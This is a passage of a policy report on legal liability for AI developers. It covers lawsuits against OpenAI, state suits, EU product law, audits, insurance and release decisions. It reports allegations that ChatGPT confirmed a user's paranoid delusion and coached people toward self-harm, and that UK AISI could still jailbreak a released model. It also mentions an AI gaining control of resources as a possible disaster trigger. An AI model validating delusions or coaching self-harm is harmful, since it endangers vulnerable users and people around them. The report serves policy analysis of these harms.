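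Seven more suits followed in California that month, four over deaths and three by people who survived a mental health crisis. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, the claims include negligence, assisted suicide and product liability, and the claimants argue that GPT-4o was not safe enough when OpenAI released it. They want ChatGPT to end conversations when a user discusses self-harm and to alert an emergency contact when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them.

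Other cases concern harm to people who weren't using the chatbot. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Both estates sued OpenAI separately. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that on 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate. Seeborg decided only that the two suits were different enough to continue at the same time, and did not rule on whether ChatGPT was unsafe.

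A California court has combined the mother's case with a dozen others, and more are being filed. The legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits on 16 October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father was among the families still fighting OpenAI in San Francisco on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

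### The states' cases

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts against the company, nine of which also name its chief executive, Sam Altman. The counts include deceptive marketing, negligence, defective design and public nuisance (harming the health or safety of the whole community). Attorney General James Uthmeier accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to the Associated Press's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026).

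A federal judge returned Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman to state court in September, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. On 28 September, Florida Attorney General Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply before the trial ends. Among other things, he wants OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and warn users of its risks every time they log in. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), he argues that the state needs to show only that it is substantially likely to win, not that it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.

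OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models three days before the request. It told FOX 13 that it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it was willing to work with Florida on industry-wide rules (*Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). OpenAI also maintains that ChatGPT is not responsible for the university shooting, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a late October account of the state's campaign, mentions the request but no decision on it.

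Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each attorney general sued in their own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis's *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026)), though reports often treat the suits as one. Eight judges could therefore reach different conclusions. The states allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, and that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to hurt themselves or others (the Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026)). They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users (Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*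 (2026)).

Texas has filed a similar suit, accusing OpenAI of releasing an "undertrained product" (FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*).

A state may find it easier than a family to win a lawsuit against OpenAI. In a consumer protection case, the state has to show that OpenAI's safety claims were likely to mislead people, which it can do with advertisements and internal documents. A family has to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death. But if a state wins a case about misleading advertising, OpenAI may only have to advertise more carefully.

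| Case | Filed | What a court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | Most claims could proceed; the parties then settled |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025 | No reported ruling on fault |
| Seven suits in California | November 2025 | No reported ruling on fault |
| Soelberg's estate | December 2025 | The suit can continue alongside his mother's estate's suit |
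| Florida | June 2026 | The case belongs in state court; no reported ruling on the injunction |
| Eight states | October 2026 | No reported ruling |

### Europe's new product law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles the question that Conway could answer only in part. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

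Liability under the directive is strict, but the victim still has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding this must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. A developer also remains liable for defects caused by its later updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

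A victim who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test results. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. Claimants already have broad rights to obtain such evidence in the United States, but these rights are much weaker in many European countries.

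The directive also allows courts to presume some of what a victim would otherwise have to prove:

- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence it was ordered to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
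- It presumes a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the victim shows that what they can't fully prove is at least likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. The last one could help claimants most in AI cases, since a family is unlikely to be able to explain how a model's weights produced a particular answer.

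A company owes a victim the same amount even if a third party's act also contributed to the damage, so a criminal's involvement wouldn't automatically protect the developer of a defective product. But the company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless the country has removed this defence. Developers will probably use this defence often, because so much about their models is still unknown.

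Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which would cover some of the conditions in the American chatbot cases. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. A hospital that lost its records in an AI-assisted attack would therefore have to sue under other laws, although an injured patient might have a claim under the directive.

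Each member state has until 9 December to write these rules into its own law. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim can't normally sue a private company under the directive itself. Models already on the market stay under the old rules unless the developer substantially modifies them.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made negligence claims over AI easier by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and letting courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so negligence claims over AI still depend on each country's law.

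### Damages and civil penalties

Damages go to the victim and depend on the harm, while a civil penalty goes to the state for breaking a rule, even if nobody was hurt. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. These laws serve a different purpose from a family's suit for damages.

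Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large frontier developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, such as failing to publish a safety framework, breaking its own framework or failing to report a serious incident. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties, but the law lets a developer's employees sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's Attorney General enforces the act, which gives private individuals no right to sue.

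These penalties are tiny for the companies concerned. Florida puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion, so a $1 million penalty for OpenAI is like a fine of about 12 cents for someone with $100,000. Ordinary consumer law can impose much larger penalties. Florida's allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so if a court counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the maximum would be $10 billion. A judge could count far fewer violations or set a lower amount.

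The frontier laws could still help a victim who sues for negligence. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat a breach of a safety law as strong evidence of negligence if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A victim might use this argument if a developer had ignored its own safety framework. The argument would work best for the severe dangers these frameworks cover, and less well for harm from bad medical advice, for example.

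### Catastrophic harm and too little testing

No court, in a reported decision, has ruled on a claim for catastrophic harm from a frontier model or held a developer liable for releasing one after too little testing. The cases so far concern harm to people who used a chatbot and, less often, to people those users attacked. Nobody has yet had to prove in court that a model helped someone build a weapon or shut down a power grid.

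Claimants have challenged OpenAI's testing, though. The Raines object that GPT-4o was tested for only a week, and Florida alleges that Altman personally pushed to launch the model without sufficient safety review. Florida argues that inadequate testing was an unfair business practice, negligence and part of a design defect. It also accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers by implying that the tests were adequate.

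Even with good evidence that a company rushed, a claimant has to prove that better testing would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Suppose a proper test would have had a 60% chance of finding the flaw, and the company would then have had an 80% chance of fixing it before release. The chance that testing would have prevented the harm is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, so the claimant could receive nothing. If the company would have fixed the flaw 90% of the time, the chance would be 54%, and the claimant could receive full damages. Some states award partial damages for a lost chance of recovery in medical cases, but courts rarely do this in other kinds of cases.

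Judges might also limit a developer's liability for a catastrophe. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes do this for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair.

The most ambitious requests in these cases are for court orders that would apply before any catastrophe. Florida wants independent approval for new models, and the eight states want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they share human values (Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026). An order like Florida's would let outside reviewers veto new models, which SB 53 doesn't. But the states' evidence is mainly about misleading advertising and harm to ChatGPT's users, and a judge could reasonably decide that this doesn't justify controlling which models OpenAI develops next. Uthmeier has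 tried to provide that justification by citing the attack on Hugging Face and Altman's own calls for caution.

That attack has also led a group of 15 states to demand answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The states say OpenAI had released the model responsible, whereas OpenAI's report calls it an internal prototype. The difference could affect a future lawsuit. If OpenAI had not released the model, a claim would have to be about how the company ran its tests rather than a decision to release it.

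OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model at the centre of many of these cases, in May 2024 and removed it from the ChatGPT app in February 2026. By December 2026, no jury was known to have decided whether the model was defective.

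## Does the threat of lawsuits encourage testing or discourage it?

The threat of lawsuits can do either. A developer that tested a model thoroughly can use the results to show a court that it took reasonable care. But a test that finds a danger also leaves proof that the developer knew about it, and juries tend to be harder on a developer that ignored a danger than on one that missed it.

The Raine family's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company shortened its testing of GPT-4o, and treats this as evidence of carelessness. It also uses OpenAI's own monitoring against the company, alleging that the monitoring flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm content and that nobody intervened. After reading the complaint, a lawyer at another developer could advise the company to test for longer or to keep fewer records.

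### How test records reach a court

Claimants in American courts can obtain such records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other and question its employees under oath. Requests must be relevant and proportionate to the case, but they can still cover test logs, draft reports and messages about a launch date. Claimants can also subpoena an outside tester's notes, even if the tester isn't a party to the case.

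A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit has to preserve its records. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to the company. But if the company never ran a test, it has no results to preserve.

A company's knowledge of a risk matters most for punitive damages. In California, a claimant must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for ordinary damages. Malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety, and the company generally owes punitive damages only if someone senior took part in the misconduct or approved it. If an executive read a red-team report before approving a launch, the report could help prove both conscious disregard and senior involvement.

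In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), Ford's own crash tests were damaging evidence against it. The tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank leaked in rear-end collisions at fairly low speeds, and Ford's engineers knew of repairs that would have cost a few dollars per car. After a 13-year-old boy was severely burned in a crash, a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Ford might have avoided the punitive damages by skipping the tests, but its mistake was to sell the car unchanged when repairing the tank could have prevented the injury.

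Red teams can find more weaknesses in an AI model than anyone knows how to fix. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 although UK AISI could still jailbreak it, and someone harmed through a similar jailbreak could show a jury the institute's findings. Jurors might not accept OpenAI's argument that every model probably has some universal jailbreak. Viscusi, in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), found that mock jurors tended to punish a company more if it had weighed the costs and benefits of a safety measure before rejecting it.

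### When it pays not to know

An invented example shows when lawsuits discourage testing. A new model has a 10% chance of a flaw that would cause $200 million of harm. A $2 million test would find the flaw, if it exists, 60% of the time, and repairing the flaw would cost $50 million. Courts in this example find it hard to blame a company for a danger it didn't know about, so victims of an undiscovered flaw win only 30% of the time.

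| Who bears the cost | Without the test | With the test and any repair |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $20 million | $13 million |
| The company, if ignorance usually excuses it | $6 million | $7.4 million |
| The company, if skipping the test counts as negligence | $20 million | $7.4 million |

The test is worth running because it lowers the total expected cost from $20 million to $13 million. But a company that can usually avoid liability by not knowing about a danger would save $1.4 million by skipping it. If courts treat skipping the test as negligence in itself, the same company saves $12.6 million by running it. The law discourages testing here because companies face too little liability for dangers they didn't know about, even with no punitive damages in the calculation.

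Shavell reached a similar conclusion in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). A strictly liable company has a reason to look for dangers whenever the search is worth its cost, because it pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger. Under negligence, a company has the right incentive only if courts also consider what it should have found out.

American courts sometimes expect manufacturers to test their products. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that manufacturers must know their products as well as an expert would and have a duty to test them. Nobody knows how much testing a court would expect of a frontier AI developer.

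A statute can require testing whether the threat of lawsuits encourages it or not. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, would require the largest developers to undergo regular outside assessments and keep the supporting material for at least five years. A developer would then have a record whether or not it wanted one, and could make that record less damaging only by acting on the findings. The bill would exempt material sent to the government from public-records requests, but that wouldn't by itself stop a claimant from demanding the same material from the developer.

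A duty to publish test results can discourage testing if companies may choose whether to test. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), Polinsky and Shavell found that companies may look for fewer dangers if they must disclose whatever they find. This can happen under negligence but not under strict liability. Requiring tests avoids the problem only if the law specifies roughly how much effort testers must make, since a company could otherwise comply with a test too shallow to find anything.

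### Testing through lawyers

A company can also try to keep test results out of court by having its lawyers commission the tests. American law protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and usually protects documents a party prepared because it expected a lawsuit. Neither protection covers the underlying facts. An engineer who knows that a filter fails has to say so if asked under oath, even if she first reported it to a lawyer.

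After a data breach in 2019, lawyers for the bank Capital One hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate, and the bank argued that the report was confidential legal work. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over, because Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for such work, would have wanted a similar report without any lawsuit, and had shared this one with about 50 employees and four regulators. The results of routine testing before an AI release would probably be even harder to keep confidential, because developers do that testing for business reasons and show the results to many people.

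Companies respond to rulings like this by writing less. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who work on data breaches and found that lawyers often tell investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, or to produce no written report. The people repairing the system then learn less about what went wrong. I expect the same at AI companies if claimants start winning cases with red-team reports, though nobody has yet published comparable evidence about AI testing.

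A developer that keeps a test confidential also limits its own defence, because it generally can't show a jury the favourable parts and withhold the rest. Lawmakers could also protect some safety records directly, as the US Congress did for medicine in 2005. It gave legal protection to certain error reports that hospitals share with patient safety organisations, but left patients' medical records available to claimants. A similar rule for AI would encourage frank reports, but it would also make negligence harder to prove.

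### Should passing a review protect the developer?

A compliance defence reduces or removes a company's liability if the company has met a standard or passed a review. This gives companies a reason to seek reviews, and the strength of the defence affects what they do afterwards.

| Legal effect of passing | What happens in court | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | The developer pays for harm even if it passed | It gains only from finding and fixing flaws |
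| Evidence of care | The court weighs the review with everything else | A rigorous review helps more than a superficial one |
| Presumption of care | The court assumes that the developer was careful unless the claimant shows otherwise | The certificate itself becomes valuable |
| Full or nearly full immunity | The claimant loses even if the developer was negligent | The developer has little reason to look beyond what the reviewer requires |

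California considered three of these. The first 2025 draft of SB 813, the law on independent verification organisations (IVOs), would have given developers an affirmative defence to claims for injury and property damage. The defence would have applied if a state-approved private body had certified the model and the certificate was valid when the harm occurred. It would have defeated a claim even if the claimant proved every part of it. The only exception was intentional misconduct.

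Supporters wanted to encourage certification without requiring it. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praises the draft for rewarding cooperation and making the law predictable for developers. The policy analyst Dean Ball had proposed a similar trade for harm that customers cause by misusing a model, according to the forum post *Liability for misuse of models*. The Independent reported that Senator Cynthia Lummis's federal RISE Act of 2025 would instead have tied protection to publishing model specifications.

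The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), was skeptical of the bill. It gives the example of a taxi company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software and uses it anyway. If a car then kills a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The analysis also points out that if companies are liable only for intentional misconduct, they have a reason not to examine a certified model, because they can't intend a harm they never discovered. That version of SB 813 could therefore have encouraged companies to test a model to get it certified, but discouraged them from testing it afterward.

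The Consumer Attorneys of California raised a different objection. They argued that courts already let a company cite its compliance with a good standard in its defence, and that victims shouldn't lose their case because a company met a poor one. Weil and Arnold (2025) make the same point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* and add that it would be historically unusual to grant legal protection in return for measures as light as transparency and outside verification.

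In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of due care that applied only to developers. The presumption was weaker than it sounds, because a claimant could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that in October, Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill and hoped to become a certifier, was planning another version with a different kind of legal protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that lawmakers later removed the presumption.

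The enacted version is much more modest. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Nobody is liable solely for failing to meet such a standard.

Under the clause, a developer could cite a thorough audit as evidence of care, while a claimant could cite the same audit to show that the developer knew of a problem and didn't fix it. Mondaq says the clause's exact meaning is unclear but thinks an audit may count in a company's favour. The software industry group BSA opposed the bill partly because it feared that courts might come to expect audits that are voluntary under the law. BSA is probably right about that effect, but in the invented example above, the company tested because testing was expected.

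No company can use the clause yet, because the state hasn't published the standards. I think evidence of care is the best of the four options for now. Unlike a presumption, it lets a court give little weight to a ten-day review and more to an 11-week investigation. But companies can't predict how much an audit will help them, so fewer may pay for one. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) reports that Connecticut is testing a similar compromise. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates will help companies in court without fully protecting them.

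### When approval bars the claim

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) gives reviewed products their strongest protection from lawsuits in American law. A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery in 1996, and he needed an emergency bypass. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter before it went on sale. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that Riegel could not sue under New York law over the catheter's design, labelling or manufacture.

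The decision depended on a federal statute that bars states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to the FDA's. The court reasoned that a jury verdict against an approved design would amount to such a requirement. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's rules.

The depth of the review mattered too. The court noted that the FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application for full approval. Most devices take an easier route, on which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. These reviews took about 20 hours. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had let patients sue over a device that took the easier route.

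*Riegel* doesn't protect AI developers, because no federal agency approves their models before release and no comparable statute exists. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't obviously change this. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), which covers the June draft that preceded the Act, says that product liability claims would survive.

If Congress created an approval process for frontier models, one sentence in the statute could block many lawsuits by victims, as *Riegel* shows. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter in that case, doubted that Congress had meant to leave injured patients without a remedy. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the court let a patient sue over the warning label on a drug that the same agency had approved, mainly because the law on drugs had no similar sentence. An AI approval would also go out of date much faster than a catheter's,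 so it would be reasonable to protect developers from lawsuits only for the version and uses that the reviewers examined.

### Should testers be liable for their mistakes?

A tester that wrongly clears a dangerous model might have to pay the victims under ordinary law. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*. The magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval, and she alleged that it hadn't tested them properly. The FRONTIER Act would remove most of this risk for the IVOs it licenses.

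A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct", a term the bill takes from a law on emergency medicines. Under that definition, the IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. The claimant must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed the government's rules can't be considered to have committed willful misconduct.

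Claimants would also have to get past a motion to dismiss before seeing any of the IVO's documents, so they would need to describe a deliberate wrong without access to the evidence in its files. The exception doesn't cover financial or property losses. If an IVO knowingly approved a model that then did $10 billion of damage to a power grid without injuring anyone, the grid's owners could not recover anything from the IVO.

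The case for immunity is that nobody would do the work without it. The software company Airia, in a blog post about the draft, says the protection encourages third parties to enter the market. Suppose that, without immunity, an IVO earns $1 million for an assessment and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of owing $5 billion. Its expected loss is $5 million, five times its fee.

That calculation applies only to an IVO that has $5 billion. A small nonprofit with $10 million could lose at most $10 million, so its expected loss would be $10,000 and it could still take the job. Unlimited liability would therefore mostly drive away the large firms that could compensate people who were harmed.

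The reply is that immunity removes a reason to be careful. An IVO that clears a dangerous model has already received its fee, and Weil argues that developers will prefer lenient IVOs. Fathom (2026) relies on competition and the loss of licences to keep IVOs honest. Losing a licence is a serious threat to a firm whose only business is verification, and under the bill an IVO can protect itself by reporting the problem and recommending an adequate fix. But the government may not discover a careless assessment until after a disaster, and an official who has just licensed an IVO may be slow to admit that licensing it was a mistake.

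Lawmakers can cap liability somewhere between a ruinous amount and almost nothing, as Germany does for financial auditors' ordinary negligence. A cap of perhaps ten times the testing fee, with compulsory insurance up to that amount, would keep AI testers in business and still make carelessness expensive. It wouldn't compensate the victims of a catastrophe, but an independent verification organization (IVO) without much money couldn't do so even if its liability were unlimited.

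### The certifier of the PIP implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants by the time French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went bankrupt, so many victims sued the German company TÜV Rheinland, which had certified PIP's quality system under European law.

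TÜV Rheinland had inspected PIP's premises eight times in ten years and announced every visit in advance. It had never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants in that time. It said that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to examine business records, test products or make surprise visits, but had to act if they saw evidence that a product might break the rules. The court left compensation largely to national law.

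Courts disagreed across countries, and sometimes within the same country. A French commercial court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2015. After France's highest court intervened, the Paris appeals court found the company negligent in 2021. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one patient's claim in 2017 but accepted in 2020 that a certifier could be liable in principle.

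These cases partly support both sides of the argument over IVOs. TÜV Rheinland faced more than a decade of litigation over someone else's fraud, which could frighten off a smaller certifier. But it was the only solvent company that many of the women could sue. A certifier that expects to pay damages also has a reason to make surprise visits before any law requires them. Under the FRONTIER Act's standard, TÜV Rheinland would have owed nothing without proof of wilful misconduct. An AI tester could be in a similar position if a small developer concealed a dangerous training run and then went bankrupt.

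### Insurers as customers for tests

Insurance could turn the distant threat of liability into a yearly premium, and an insurer can charge more or refuse cover if the developer won't allow a good test. Weil and Arnold stress that this depends on liability. If victims can't win in court, the company has nothing to insure against, and premiums won't reflect the real danger even if insurance is compulsory.

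Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of products. Fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned down and needed honest tests of electrical equipment. American car insurers still fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. In both cases the testers answered to insurers, who lost money if the tests were wrong, while an IVO would answer to a developer that wants to pass.

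He therefore wants the insurers in his compulsory scheme to take over the job of the IVOs. An annual policy would cover the whole company, and the insurer would reassess it after a major change, such as starting a new frontier training run or publishing a model's weights. Developers that are hard to evaluate would pay more, which would give them a reason to grant testers better access.

Some insurers, however, are trying to exclude AI risks from their policies. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were asking US regulators for permission to do so. In January 2026 the insurance data company Verisk introduced standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers have no reason to demand tests for risks they exclude, although exclusions can also create a market for separate AI policies. Weil notes that Munich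 Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and that underwriters at Lloyd's of London now cover some losses from chatbot errors.

Insurers also have little data. They can price car insurance from millions of past claims, but no AI model has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that developers' safety frameworks describe. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses, by charging cautious premiums. This shows that insurers can sell such policies, but they may charge careful and careless developers nearly the same premium, which would do little to reward testing.

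No insurer could cover the largest losses. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe could cost as much. Because an insurer can go bankrupt before paying such a claim in full, its premiums leave out most of that risk. Weil suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a disaster that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do, and having the government cover part of the rest. He also argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as better containment during tests, would make catastrophes less likely. That is probably true of containment, but such precautions are less likely to help against a danger that first appears in a much more capable model.

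### Catastrophe bonds

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose raising more money from investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive a high annual payment from the company that wants protection. If a specified disaster occurs, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

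Investors in these bonds usually want several times the loss they expect on average. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and an extra return of four to six times that amount, so the developer's annual payment is

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the money in the fund. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. They think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even the larger figure is small beside the losses these bonds are supposed to cover.

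The bonds could create demand for outside tests, because each developer's payment would depend on a safety index built from work like that of METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI. The incentive would be weak at first. If the best score reduced a company's payment on $100 million of cover from 14% to 10%, the company would save $4 million a year, and a frontier developer could easily earn more than that by releasing a model a few days earlier. The testers behind the index would also come under new pressure, because their scores would affect how much developers pay.

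The disaster that would trigger payment is also hard to define. A court ruling would be an accurate trigger but could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might not match the real harm. Using total losses across the industry would avoid disputes over whose model caused the harm, but careful developers would then pay for harm caused by careless ones. Another reason for investors to hesitate is that an AI disaster would probably push down the price of their technology shares at the same time.

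### Researchers who test without permission

Independent researchers also face legal risks. Companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and a researcher who tries may lose their account or be sued. US laws against hacking and bypassing copyright protections add to the uncertainty. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that the generator could produce near-copies of film scenes.

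In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow its rules for reporting weaknesses. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. Independent reviewers could help decide who qualifies for this protection. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

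Researchers need protection from account closures as much as from lawsuits, because a company can stop research by closing an account without going to court. Protection from closures is also harder to grant, because a criminal looking for instructions to make a weapon can claim to be a researcher, and the two may type the same prompts. Approving researchers in advance would help, but if the developer alone decides whom to approve, it can exclude its critics.

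Progress since then has been partial. In October 2024 the US Librarian of Congress refused to create a copyright exception for research on AI trustworthiness, reasoning that the researchers' problems came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and many of the same colleagues, called for standard reports of flaws, wider legal protection and a way to warn every developer whose models might share a weakness. In January 2026 the bounty company HackerOne published template terms that developers can adopt to authorise good-faith AI research, but researchers are still at risk if a developer doesn't adopt them.

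Developers' own liability may make them less welcoming to outside researchers. Once a researcher has reported a dangerous flaw, the company can no longer say it didn't know, and if it does nothing, it is in Ford's position. A company that worries about this has a reason to keep its reporting programme narrow, so a legal safe harbour would probably protect more research than voluntary promises do.

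### Why rules and liability can work better together

Shavell argues for using liability and regulation together mainly because some companies can't pay for the harm they cause and others escape lawsuits. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) adds that a company often can't tell in advance what a court will consider reasonable care. If that uncertainty is large, the company may spend too little on safety, because extra care is certain to cost money but only slightly improves its chances in court. A minimum safety standard can correct this. The best standard is lower when liability also applies than when the government relies on the standard alone.

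In this invented example, a developer chooses how much to test a model. Courts are unpredictable, so thorough testing only slightly reduces the developer's chance of losing a lawsuit after an accident.

| Testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Total cost to everyone | Chance of losing in court | Company's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $100 million | 40% | $40 million |
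| Basic | $15 million | $80 million | $95 million | 38% | $45.4 million |
| Thorough | $32 million | $30 million | $62 million | 35% | $42.5 million |

Thorough testing is best for everyone, but with liability alone the company does no testing, because that is its cheapest option at $40 million. With only a rule that requires basic testing, it does only basic testing. With both liability and the rule, it can no longer skip testing, and thorough testing becomes its cheapest option. The government doesn't need to know exactly what thorough testing involves, which helps because nobody has settled that yet for frontier models.

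The example assumes that the company could pay the full damages. If it could pay at most $10 million, it would have almost no reason to go beyond the basic test, so the rule itself would have to require more.

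## Who decides on release, and how do the three checks enter the decision?

Requiring tests does not settle who acts on the results. As of December 2026, no US or EU law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. The company's managers decide, and they receive test results through the company's own safety framework. But the US government interfered with two major releases in the summer of 2026, once through export controls and once through a request.

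### How a framework turns a result into a decision

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds for each severe danger. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For hacking, "Critical" means roughly that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

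OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability on two browsers, Chromium and Firefox. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the Critical level. It also said that thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model, which was one reason it gave for stronger safeguards and a gradual release. This caution is sensible because a failed attempt is only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. It also means that much of the decision depended on judgement rather than the threshold.

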